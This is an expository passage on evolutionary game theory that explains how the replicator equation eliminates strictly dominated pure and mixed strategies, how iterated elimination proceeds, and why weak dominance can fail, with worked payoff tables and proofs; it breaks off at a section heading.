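# How evolutionary dynamics eliminate dominated strategies, and how play continues in zero-sum games

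## Games, dominance and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game against one another, and in which the strategies that earn more become more common. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces its growth to biological problems of the 1960s and 1970s, such as sex ratios and the restraint animals show in fights. Economists later used the same mathematics to model learning and imitation. Some of the theory's oldest results concern bad strategies. One would expect a strategy to disappear if it earns less than some alternative whatever the opponents do, and its disappearance may make other strategies bad. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process can stop with several strategies still present, and their shares may then rise and fall forever. Whether any of this happens depends on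 how strategies spread and on how "bad" is defined.

### Payoffs and best replies

A finite two-player game gives each player a list of options, the pure strategies. The payoff matrix A records what the row player earns: its entry aᵢⱼ is her payoff when she plays i and her opponent plays j. A second matrix, B, records the column player's payoffs in the same way. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the row player's matrix is this:

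| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A mixed strategy x = (x₁, …, xₙ) assigns a probability xᵢ to each pure strategy i. Its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that assigns probability 1 to a single choice. Against an opponent playing the mixed strategy y, the pure strategy i earns (Ay)ᵢ on average, which is the sum of the payoffs aᵢⱼ weighted by the probabilities yⱼ. The mixed strategy x earns x·Ay, the average of these expected payoffs weighted by the probabilities xᵢ. In an example from *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023), the opponent plays rock with probability 1/6, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 1/2. Rock then earns 1/6, paper −1/3 and scissors 1/6.

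A best reply to y is a strategy that earns at least as much against y as any other strategy. Against Nachbar's opponent, rock, scissors and every mixture of the two are best replies, while any strategy that plays paper with positive probability earns less. In general, a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best reply.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomize. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players give each option probability 1/3. This equilibrium is fully mixed, meaning that every pure strategy has positive weight. Each player's pure strategies are then all best replies, so they all earn the same payoff. Looking for a fully mixed equilibrium therefore means solving a set of linear equations and checking that every number in the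 solution is positive. Many games have no such solution.

### Dominance

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more against every pure strategy of the opponent. It then also earns more against every mixed strategy, because a payoff against a mixture is an average of payoffs against pure strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never earns less and earns more against at least one opposing strategy.

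The strategy that does the dominating may have to be a mixture. Nachbar gives this example, with the row player's payoffs only:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 10 |
| Bottom | 4 | 4 |

Neither Top nor Middle dominates Bottom, because Top earns nothing against Right and Middle does worse than Bottom against Left. But tossing a coin between Top and Middle dominates it, because the expected payoff is 5 whatever the opponent does, while Bottom always earns 4. Comparing only pure strategies would miss this. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) proves that a dominating mixture never needs more pure strategies than the smaller of the two players' strategy counts, so two are enough against an opponent with two strategies.

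If Bottom's payoffs rise from 4 to 6, Bottom strictly dominates the half-and-half mixture of Top and Middle, which still earns 5. Yet nothing dominates Top, which is the best choice against Left, or Middle, which is the best choice against Right. A dominated mixed strategy can thus consist entirely of undominated pure strategies, so the disappearance of a dominated mixed strategy does not imply that any particular pure strategy in it disappears.

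In a finite two-player game, a pure strategy s is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any mixed strategy of the opponent. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, credits this result to David Pearce (1984). One direction is obvious, because if some strategy always earns more than s, then s is never a best reply.

For the other half, suppose that no strategy strictly dominates s. Each mixed strategy available to the player has a list of gains over s, one for each pure strategy of the opponent. The set of these lists is convex, and it contains no list whose entries are all positive, because the corresponding strategy would strictly dominate s. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some hyperplane separates this set from the all-positive lists. The hyperplane's coefficients are non-negative and not all zero, so dividing them by their sum gives a mixed strategy for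 the opponent. No alternative gains anything over s against that mixed strategy, so s is a best reply to it.

The two versions of Nachbar's table illustrate the result. Let q be the probability that the opponent plays Left. When Bottom's payoff is 4, Top is the best reply for q above 1/2 and Middle for q below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 both give an expected payoff of 5, so Bottom is never a best reply. When Bottom's payoff is 6, it is a best reply for every q from 2/5 to 3/5. It is still not a best reply to either of the opponent's pure strategies, so the theorem has to be stated in terms of mixed strategies.

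A pure strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any fully mixed strategy. The corresponding equivalence for strict dominance fails with three or more players unless one also considers correlated choices by the opponents. Nachbar gives a three-player counterexample.

### Removing strategies in rounds

Once a player has dropped her dominated strategies, her opponent faces a smaller game, in which further strategies may be dominated. Iterated elimination removes dominated strategies, then those that become dominated in what remains, and so on until there is nothing left to remove. Apt works through the following game, in which each cell shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

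| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Row 1 strictly dominates row 3, and column b strictly dominates column c, so row 3 and column c are eliminated first. Row 1 ties with row 2 in column c, so it strictly dominates row 2 only once column c is eliminated. Column a ties with column b in row 2, but after row 2 is eliminated, a earns 0 against row 1 while b earns 1. Column a is therefore eliminated last, leaving row 1 against column b as the only outcome.

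In a finite game, the order in which strictly dominated strategies are removed does not affect the result, even if mixed strategies count as dominating strategies. Removing them also neither creates nor destroys Nash equilibria. Removing weakly dominated strategies, however, can destroy an equilibrium. Apt shows this by adding a third option, "edge", to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players get −1 whenever either picks edge. Edge is weakly dominated for each player, but the game's only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to choose it, so elimination removes that equilibrium. In other games, the strategies that remain can depend on the order in which weakly dominated strategies are removed.

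A strategy can also survive elimination without being used in any equilibrium. Nachbar gives a game in which each player has three strategies and all of them survive, although the only equilibrium uses just one per player. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy is dominated, so none is eliminated.

The usual justification for iterated elimination is that players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. Bacteria meet none of these conditions. According to Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, a key issue for evolutionary game theory is whether evolution nonetheless supports concepts based on rationality. Avoiding strictly dominated strategies is perhaps the most basic of these concepts.

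### From probabilities to shares

The vector x can also describe a population whose members meet in random pairs, where xᵢ is the share that plays pure strategy i. Then (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of someone who plays i, and x·Ax is the average payoff in the whole population. We call x the state of the population, and a state is interior if every share is positive.

The rule of change comes from Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that each individual uses one pure strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. Suppose that nᵢ individuals play i, out of N in all, and that their number grows at the rate rᵢ. The total then grows at the average rate r̄, and differentiating the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N gives xᵢ′ = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where the prime stands for the rate of change over time. If payoffs measure growth rates, this becomes the replicator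 equation:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]

A strategy's share grows in proportion to its present size, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. If a population plays rock, paper and scissors with shares 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the payoffs are 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6, as in Nachbar's example, and their average, weighted by the shares, is 0. Rock and scissors therefore grow at the rate 1/6, while paper shrinks at the rate 1/3.

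Hofbauer and Sigmund point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks. The equation is deterministic because it assumes an infinitely large population or treats the shares as expected values. Taylor and Jonker observe that it does not require individuals to be fixed types. If they mix strategies, xᵢ can be the overall proportion of time they spend on strategy i.

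Some games have distinct roles, such as buyer and seller, and these call for two populations. With shares x in one and y in the other, the equations are

xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

yⱼ′ = yⱼ[(Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By]

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. Each strategy's payoff now depends on the state of the other population, but the average that it has to beat is that of its own.

Because the bracket is multiplied by xᵢ, xᵢ′ is zero whenever xᵢ is zero, so an absent strategy stays absent however well it would do. Reproduction and copying multiply the strategies already present and introduce no new ones. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma a cooperator earns 4 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector earns 6 and 1 respectively. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, but a population made up entirely of cooperators never changes, because there are no defectors to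 multiply. If there is any positive share of defectors at the start, however small, they eventually take over. Theorems about which strategies die out therefore assume an interior starting state, meaning one in which every strategy is present.

A share that starts positive also stays positive at every finite time, because payoffs in a finite game are bounded and so the share can shrink no faster than exponentially. Eliminating a pure strategy therefore means that its share tends to zero over time. The dynamics eliminate a mixed strategy p if the weighted geometric mean of its components' shares, which is the product of the factors xᵢ raised to the powers pᵢ, tends to zero. For the half-and-half mixture of Top and Middle, this mean is the square root of the product of their two shares. If it tends to zero, then at any late enough time at least one of the two strategies is rare, but which one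 is rare may change, and neither has to die out.

All strategies earn the same payoff at an interior state that does not change. In a single population, such a state is a best reply to itself and therefore a fully mixed equilibrium. A state on the boundary can be at rest without being an equilibrium, as is the case for a population of cooperators.

A two-player game is zero-sum if B = −A. Every such game has a value, an average payoff that the row player can guarantee herself and that the column player can stop her from exceeding. When a single population plays the game, both players in each meeting have the same options, and their payoffs do not depend on who counts as the row player. The zero-sum condition then requires aᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ for every pair of strategies, so the matrix is antisymmetric, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the value is 0. The average payoff x·Ax is also 0 in every state,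 because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the replicator equation simplifies to xᵢ′ = xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ.

When a population starts in an interior state and follows the replicator equation or a related rule, which strategies die out, and how do the shares of the surviving strategies change afterwards? Akin showed in 1980 that a game lacks a fully mixed equilibrium exactly when one mixed strategy dominates another, at least weakly. In zero-sum games, the surviving strategies' shares can return repeatedly to nearly the same values without ever settling.

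## Why a strictly dominated strategy dies out under the replicator equation

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows whenever the strategy earns more than the population average. A dominated strategy's share can therefore grow for a while, if most of the population is playing strategies that earn even less. For this reason, the proof that it eventually dies out compares it with the strategy that dominates it, not with the average.

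### The ratio of two shares

Dividing both sides of the replicator equation by xᵢ turns the left side into xᵢ′/xᵢ, which is the rate of change of the natural logarithm of xᵢ:

(ln xᵢ)′ = (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay

Here y is the state of the opposing population. If there is only one population, y = x. The same equation holds for any other strategy j, with the same average payoff x·Ay. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the average:

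(ln(xᵢ/xⱼ))′ = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ⱼ

The logarithm of the ratio of strategy i's share to strategy j's share changes at a rate equal to i's payoff minus j's. *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984) lists this as the quotient rule. Over any period, the log-ratio changes by the total payoff advantage that i accumulates over j.

In *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012) derive the same equation from a model of learning. A player keeps a running total of what each pure strategy would have earned and plays each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. In continuous time, these probabilities follow the replicator equation. The ratio of two strategies' probabilities then depends on their running totals and initial probabilities.

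If each of two strategies is sometimes the better one, the accumulated advantage can rise and fall. If i strictly dominates j, it can only rise. The opponent has finitely many pure strategies, so there is one against which i's advantage over j is smallest. Call this smallest advantage ε. It is positive, and because payoffs against mixtures are averages, the advantage is never below ε in any state. Therefore

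xⱼ(t)/xᵢ(t) ≤ [xⱼ(0)/xᵢ(0)] e^(−εt)

The share xᵢ is at most 1, so xⱼ tends to zero at least as fast as the right-hand side.

The bound holds however y moves, whether the opposing population settles down, cycles or changes erratically. A third strategy may also be driving i out, in which case j disappears even faster.

The replicator equation depends only on payoff differences, so adding the same amount to every entry in a column of the payoff matrix has no effect on the shares. For instance, a bonus that everyone receives for meeting a cooperator would not help cooperators survive. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) call adding a constant to a column in this way a "gauge transformation", a term from physics.

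### How fast cooperators disappear

In a prisoner's dilemma with the commonly used payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the row player earns:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the first incentive greed and the second fear. If c is the share of cooperators in a single population, defectors earn on average 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c more than cooperators. The logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore falls at the rate 1 + c.

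Suppose the population starts with 99% cooperators. The ratio of cooperators to defectors is then 99, and its logarithm is about 4.6. The ratio reaches 0.01 when its logarithm has fallen to about −4.6, a drop of about 9.2. The logarithm falls at a rate equal to the defectors' advantage, which is always between 1 and 2, so the drop takes between about 4.6 and 9.2 units of time. Solving the equation exactly gives about 6.6. The upper bound is longer because it assumes an advantage of 1 throughout, but the advantage is almost 2 while cooperators are common.

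The average payoff falls from 2.99 to about 1.03 over the same period. Cooperators disappear because they earn less than the defectors around them, even though a population of cooperators earns three times as much as a population of defectors.

The starting shares have a small effect on the guaranteed time because they enter through a logarithm. If only one individual in a million defects at first, the time only doubles, to 18.4. The size of the payoff advantage matters much more. Dividing every payoff by 100 slows everything down 100-fold, so the guaranteed time for the original population becomes 920. A strictly dominated strategy can therefore remain common for a long time if it is only slightly worse than its alternative.

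Laraki and Mertikopoulos note that no strategy's share can shrink faster than exponentially under the replicator equation, so dominated strategies decline at the fastest order of speed it allows. The elimination of dominated strategies depends on growth rates being expected payoffs. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues replace them with a score based on the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, cooperators take over instead.

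### The same argument for mixed strategies

Suppose now that a mixed strategy p strictly dominates a mixed strategy q. There is no single pair of shares to compare, but one can take a weighted average of the logarithms. For any mixed strategy p, let G(p) be the geometric mean of the shares weighted by p, so that ln G(p) = Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ. The quantity to follow is the logarithm of the ratio of G(p) to G(q):

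w = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln xᵢ

Inserting the replicator equation gives its rate of change:

w′ = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] = p·Ay − q·Ay

The average payoff x·Ay cancels because the weights in p and the weights in q each add up to 1. This leaves the payoff of p minus the payoff of q, so w serves the same purpose as the log-ratio did for two pure strategies, and equals it when p and q are pure.

Strict dominance makes w′ positive in every state. As before, p's advantage over q has a positive minimum ε, so w cannot level off. Without this minimum, w could rise forever and still level off. Viossat proves that the minimum is positive for a more general class of games, in which the opponent may have infinitely many strategies. The proof there uses compactness: a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of mixed strategies attains its minimum, so if it is positive everywhere, its minimum is positive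 too. Weak dominance does not guarantee a positive minimum, so this proof does not cover it.

It follows that w(t) ≥ w(0) + εt. Shares are at most 1, so G(p) is at most 1 as well, and therefore

G(q) = G(p) e^(−w) ≤ e^(−w(0)) e^(−εt)

The geometric mean of q's components falls to zero at least exponentially, so the dynamics eliminate q.

The proof needs an interior starting state, because w is undefined if one of p's components is missing.

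When q is a pure strategy, G(q) is its share. A pure strategy therefore disappears if another pure strategy or a mixture strictly dominates it. When q is a mixture, the theorem applies only to the geometric mean of several shares.

Akin (1980) proved the original result in *Domination or Equilibrium*, but later papers describe it differently. Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, credits Akin with showing that strictly dominated pure strategies die out. Viossat credits the same paper with the version in which both the dominated and the dominating strategy may be mixed. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, note that the question of whether evolution removes dominated strategies has several meanings, depending partly on whether the strategies are pure or mixed.

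Later papers apply the method to other models. Imhof tracks the same weighted difference of logarithms, with the sign reversed, in a model with random shocks. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) uses a weighted sum of log-ratios for a model in which strategies belong to classes of similar options.

### A pure strategy that only a mixture dominates

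Consider a game with two populations, in which the row player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 4 |

Top is worse than Middle against Right, and Bottom is worse than Middle against Left, so neither dominates it. The half-and-half mixture of Top and Bottom earns 2 against either column and dominates Middle by exactly 1. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the shares of Top, Middle and Bottom,

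w = ½ ln x₁ + ½ ln x₃ − ln x₂

increases at the constant rate 1, whatever the opposing population does. Hence

x₂/√(x₁x₃) = K e^(−t)

where K is the value of the left side at the start. Since x₁ and x₃ add up to at most 1, the square root of their product is at most ½. If all three shares are equal at first, K is 1 and Middle's share is at most ½e^(−t), which is about 0.3% at time 5.

No individual needs to play the dominating mixture for Middle to die out. When the opponents mostly play Left, Middle gains on Bottom but loses ground to Top, and when they mostly play Right, the reverse happens. If they play only Left, for example, ln(x₂/x₃) rises at rate 1 and ln(x₂/x₁) falls at rate 3. The two growth rates add up to −2 whatever the opponents play, so Middle cannot keep up with both Top and Bottom.

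A strictly dominated strategy's share can still grow for a time. Suppose the population starts with 1% Top, 9% Middle and 90% Bottom, and the opponents always play Left. Bottom earns nothing, so Middle at first earns much more than the average, and its share climbs to about 15% by time 0.85. But Top grows faster than Middle throughout, and once Top is common, the average payoff exceeds Middle's payoff of 1 and Middle's share falls. By time 3, it is down to about 0.1%.

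Bottom also dies out along this path, although it is half of the mixture that dominates Middle. This does not change the constant rate of w. Both √(x₁x₃) and x₂ tend to zero, but x₂ does so faster.

Without Bottom, the population lacks half of the mixture that dominates Middle, so Middle can survive. If the opponents always play Right, Top earns 0 and Middle earns 1, so Middle takes over.

### A mixture that a pure strategy dominates

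The roles are reversed in a game that Viossat analyses. A single population plays it, and the payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The half-and-half mixture of strategies 1 and 2 earns 1.5 against strategy 1, 1.5 against strategy 2 and 0 against strategy 3. Strategy 3 earns 2, 2 and 1 against the same strategies, so it strictly dominates the mixture, always earning at least 0.5 more. But nothing dominates strategy 1 or strategy 2 on its own, because each is the best reply to itself, earning 3 where strategy 3 earns 2.

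The general argument gives

√(x₁x₂) ≤ K e^(−t/2)

where K is now the starting value of √(x₁x₂)/x₃. Squaring both sides shows that the product x₁x₂ falls at least as fast as e^(−t), up to a constant factor. Strategies 1 and 2 cannot both remain common.

Strategy 1 earns 3x₁ and strategy 2 earns 3x₂, so ln(x₁/x₂) changes at the rate 3(x₁ − x₂). If one of the two is more common at the start, its share therefore grows relative to the other's. The rarer strategy's share is at most √(x₁x₂), which tends to zero, so that strategy dies out. If the two start with equal shares, they remain equal and both die out.

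Suppose that strategy 2 is the rarer one. Once it has almost gone, strategy 1 earns about 3x₁ and strategy 3 about 1 + x₁. Strategy 1 has the advantage if its share is above one half, and strategy 3 if it is below. The outcome therefore varies with the starting state:

| Starting shares of 1, 2 and 3 | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 1 |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 2 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 3 |

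The path can also end at an even split between strategies 1 and 3, or between 2 and 3, but only from starting states exactly on the borders between these outcomes. Viossat observes that every interior path converges to one of these two splits or to a population that uses a single strategy.

In the first row of the table, strategy 1 takes over and strategies 2 and 3 vanish, even though strategy 3 dominates the mixture of strategies 1 and 2. This is consistent with the theorem because √(x₁x₂) tends to zero faster than x₃ does.

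### What eliminating a mixture means

Laraki and Mertikopoulos use a simpler definition, in which a mixed strategy is extinct when the smallest share among its components tends to zero. This is equivalent to the definition through geometric means because the geometric mean is never below the smallest share, and it tends to zero whenever the smallest share does. For a half-and-half mixture, if the smaller share is one in ten thousand, the mean is at most one in a hundred.

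They add a third formulation using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence of the population's state x from the mixed strategy q is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/xᵢ), which equals a constant minus ln G(q). It tends to infinity exactly when G(q) tends to zero. For a strictly dominated q, it grows at least linearly with time.

If individuals can play mixed strategies themselves, elimination means more directly that those who play q die out. Viossat (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, supposes that a fraction α of the population plays q and the rest play other things. In the game above, this group would play strategies 1 and 2 half of the time each, so x₁ and x₂ would each be at least α/2, and α could not exceed 2√(x₁x₂). When x₁x₂ tends to zero, α must too, and the group dies out. The argument works for any mixture,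 with a different constant in place of 2.

This bound also matters to an observer who sees only the overall shares and so cannot tell whether strategies 1 and 2 come from two groups of specialists or from one group that mixes. According to Viossat, such an observer can be sure that any group playing q has died out only if the dynamics eliminate q.

Viossat considers the concept useful even for populations in which everyone plays a pure strategy, partly because it allows a comparison with rationalizable strategies, those that players could choose if their rationality were common knowledge. In this game, a rational player could choose either strategy 1 or strategy 2 but would never toss a coin between them. Comparing only pure strategies would miss this restriction. Mixed strategies also help explain why some other adjustment rules eliminate one kind of dominated strategy but not another.

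The game above illustrates another, practical reason. No pure strategy in it is dominated, so the theorem for pure strategies does not apply. The theorem for mixtures shows that every interior path moves towards the two edges of the state space where strategy 1 or strategy 2 is absent. Only two strategies remain on each edge, and comparing their payoffs completes the analysis. Viossat suggests that this is probably the most elementary way to find where the paths end.

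In that game one component eventually stays rare, but in others the components take turns being rare. *Recurrence of the Unfit* (Akin and Hofbauer, 1982) gives a four-strategy example in which domination drives a geometric mean to zero but no strategy is eliminated. According to Sigmund, every interior path in this example approaches a cycle through all four corners of the state space. Each strategy in turn takes up almost the whole population, becomes extremely rare, and later returns.

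## How elimination proceeds round by round

If strategy B dominates strategy A only after the first round of elimination removes the opponents' strategy C, then A must do better than B against C. A can therefore gain on B while C is common. Under the replicator equation, A still dies out eventually because C is dying out.

### The induction

If two populations start in interior states and follow the replicator equation, the share of every pure strategy removed by iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies tends to zero. The log-ratio argument proves this for the first round. For later rounds, suppose it holds for every strategy removed in the first k rounds, and let i be a row strategy removed in round k + 1. Then some strategy p, pure or mixed, earns more than i against every column strategy that remains after round k. Let ε be the smallest of these advantages. Against the column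 strategies already removed, i may earn more than p. Let M be the largest such advantage, or zero if there is none.

If η is the combined share of the removed strategies in the column population, then p's advantage over i is at least

(1 − η)ε − ηM = ε − η(ε + M)

This is at least ε/2 once η is no larger than ε/[2(ε + M)]. By assumption η tends to zero, so after some time T it stays below that threshold. From then on, the logarithm of the ratio of G(p) to xᵢ rises at a rate of at least ε/2. All shares are still positive at T, so the logarithm starts from a finite value, however common i has become. Therefore, by the first-round argument, starting at T, i's share tends to zero. The same reasoning applies to the column player, and since a finite game has only finitely many rounds, repeating it covers them all.

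Viossat gives essentially this induction and traces it to three papers from the 1990s, by Nachbar, by Samuelson and Zhang, and by Hofbauer and Weibull. Each paper covers a different class of adjustment rules.

The factor of one half is only a convenience. The shares of the removed strategies fall exponentially, so the total that i can gain from them is finite. In the long run, i's share is therefore at most a constant times e^(−εt), which falls at the same rate as if those strategies had never existed. The removed strategies affect only the constant, which can be very large.

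Strategies dominated in the first round die out however the opponents behave, but elimination in later rounds depends on the opponents' dominated strategies dying out too. If half of the column population played a dominated strategy forever, a row strategy that did well against it could also survive forever.

In a dominance-solvable game, iterated elimination leaves each player with a single pure strategy. The shares of all other strategies tend to zero, so every interior path converges to the remaining pair, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Strategies removed in different rounds can decline at the same time. In Apt's three-by-three game, iterated elimination removes row 2 only after column c, and column a only after row 2. Under the replicator equation, however, both row 2 and column a decline from the start. Row 2's share falls relative to row 1's at a rate equal to 1 minus c's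 share, and a's share falls relative to b's at a rate equal to row 1's share.

If a player has several strategies left, the induction shows only that the populations approach the smaller game. Some of the remaining strategies may still vanish, as happens in zero-sum games.

### A doomed strategy that first takes over

The rounds can also be far apart. In this game each cell shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

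| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 9 |

U always earns 1 more than D, so D is eliminated first. R is not dominated at the start, because it earns 9 against D while L earns nothing. Once D is gone, L earns 1 more than R against U, so R is eliminated second, leaving U against L.

Suppose both populations start with even shares. D's share at time t is then d = 1/(1 + e^t). R earns 9d and L earns 1 − d, so the logarithm of the ratio of R to L changes at the rate 10d − 1. It rises as long as more than a tenth of the row population plays D, which is until time ln 9, or about 2.2. Integrating gives

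ln(R/L) = 9t − 10 ln[(1 + e^t)/2]

and from this the shares follow:

| Time | Share of D | Share of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 94% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 94% |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 11.5 | 0.001% | 1% |

At time 4 almost everyone in the row population plays U, and almost everyone in the column population still plays R. R then earns about 0.16, while L would earn 0.98. L grows quickly relative to R, but it starts from a very small share. Someone observing the column population at any time between 1 and 4 would probably expect R to win.

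In the notation of the proof, ε is 1 and M is 9, so the threshold for D's share is 5%. D's share falls to that level at time ln 19, about 2.9, and after that L's advantage is at least one half.

The delay grows with the payoff that R earns from the disappearing strategy. If that payoff is 99 instead of 9, L's share falls to about 2 in 10²⁸ before it recovers, and R does not drop back to half until about time 69. No real population is large enough to contain so small a share, so L would die out long before reaching it, and R would remain. The theorem is correct for the replicator equation, where a share can become arbitrarily small without reaching zero, but how far it applies to finite populations depends on how low L's share falls.

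### Mixed strategies need at most one more round

Iterated elimination can also remove mixed strategies. Viossat notes that this is equivalent to eliminating pure strategies until no more can be removed, then eliminating mixed strategies in a single round. The process therefore ends even though a finite game has infinitely many mixed strategies, and the induction carries over. Under the replicator equation, the weighted geometric mean for any iteratively dominated mixed strategy tends to zero.

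Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, compare the two procedures round by round, and for a wider class of games, in which strategy sets may be infinite but must be compact, and payoffs must be continuous. They prove that if the procedure for pure strategies ends at round M, the one for mixed strategies ends at M or M + 1. In their example the extra round is needed:

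| | R | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| M | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| D | 2.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 | 2.1, 1 |

An even mixture of L and C strictly dominates R. Once R is gone, no other pure strategy is dominated: U is the best reply to L, M is the best reply to C, and D is the best reply to an even mixture of L and C. The elimination of pure strategies therefore ends after one round.

The row player's mixtures of U and M survive that first round because they earn 4 against R, where D earns only 2.1. Once R is removed, an even mixture of U and M earns 2 against both remaining columns, which is less than D earns. Any strategy that puts positive weight on both U and M is then dominated, because moving equal amounts of weight from each to D raises the payoff. The second round removes all such mixtures but no pure strategies.

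Elimination stops there because the row player's mixtures matter to the column player only through the pure strategies in them. U and M are still available on their own, so losing their mixtures changes none of the column player's comparisons. Echenique and Friedenberg turn this idea into a proof. They show that, in each round, it is enough to test a mixed strategy against the opponents' surviving pure strategies and to look for better alternatives among mixtures of the player's own surviving pure strategies.

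How many rounds it takes to eliminate mixed strategies matters because researchers infer players' reasoning from their choices. A researcher who sees someone play U cannot tell whether the player deliberately chose U, which is undominated, or tossed a coin between U and M, a mixed strategy that is dominated. If mixtures took many more rounds to eliminate than pure strategies, researchers could infer little from observed play about how far the players had reasoned.

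Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of √(x_U x_M)/x_D changes at the rate 2r − 0.1, where r is R's share. It rises while r is above 5% and falls once r drops below 5%. Eventually, at least one of U and M is therefore rare at any given time, although neither is dominated.

### Weak dominance breaks the chain

The induction needs a strict advantage that remains after the removed strategies are gone. A weakly dominated strategy may be worse only against strategies that are disappearing. Suppose that L strictly dominates R, always earning 1 more, and that D earns 1 less than U against R and the same as U against L. If both populations start with even shares, R's share at time t is 1/(1 + e^t), and the logarithm of the ratio of D to U falls at a rate equal to that share. The total fall is the integral of R's share over all time, which is ln 2. The ratio of D to U therefore falls from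 1 towards ½, and D's share of its population approaches one third.

As in the example with payoffs of 9, the disappearing strategy, R, has a limited total effect. D has no constant disadvantage to outweigh that effect this time, so its only loss is the limited one caused by R. The final ratio of D to U is the initial ratio multiplied by L's initial share. If D and U start with equal shares and 99% of the column population plays R at first, D ends up at about 1%.

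A strategy that survives in this way can help others survive. Suppose the game has a third column, C, against which U and D again earn the same, and C earns 1 less than L against U and 4 more than L against D. Elimination with weak dominance removes R and D, then C, and leaves U against L. But if the two rows start with equal shares, and the three columns do too, D's share never falls below one third. C therefore always earns at least 2/3 more than L and takes over the column population, while L dies out.

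In general, the logarithm of the ratio of a weakly dominated strategy's share to that of the strategy that dominates it falls without limit only if the shares of the opposing strategies against which it does worse add up to infinity over time. They do if any one of them stays above some positive level. In an example that Laraki and Mertikopoulos take from a textbook by Weibull, a competitor can enter a market or stay out, and a monopolist can fight an entrant or share the market. Fighting is worse than sharing if the competitor enters and equally good otherwise. Where fighting is common, entrants do badly and entry dies out. Fighting then survives because there is hardly any entry to put it at a disadvantage.

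Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give sufficient conditions for a class of imitative rules, including the replicator equation, to select against strategies removed by a sequence of rounds of weak dominance. They apply these conditions to Bertrand duopolies, in which two sellers compete on price, and to first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Their 2017 working paper of the same title also covers the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and the p-beauty contest, which is won by whoever guesses closest to a given fraction of the average guess.

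The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why weak dominance matters in applications. One strategy is to cooperate until the other player defects and to defect from then on. A variant that always defects in the last round weakly but not strictly dominates it, because the two earn the same against someone who defects from the start. If only strictly dominated strategies are eliminated, the original strategy survives, and the usual argument that cooperation unravels from the last round backwards cannot begin.

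Kuzmics (2011), in *On the elimination of dominated strategies in stochastic models of evolution*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for random best-reply rules in large populations to eliminate every weakly dominated pure strategy in the long run. The main requirement is that the learning rate's sensitivity to small payoff differences exceed a certain cut-off. This fits the examples above, where the payoff difference shrinks towards zero before the dominated strategy is eliminated.

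### When payoffs act as acceleration

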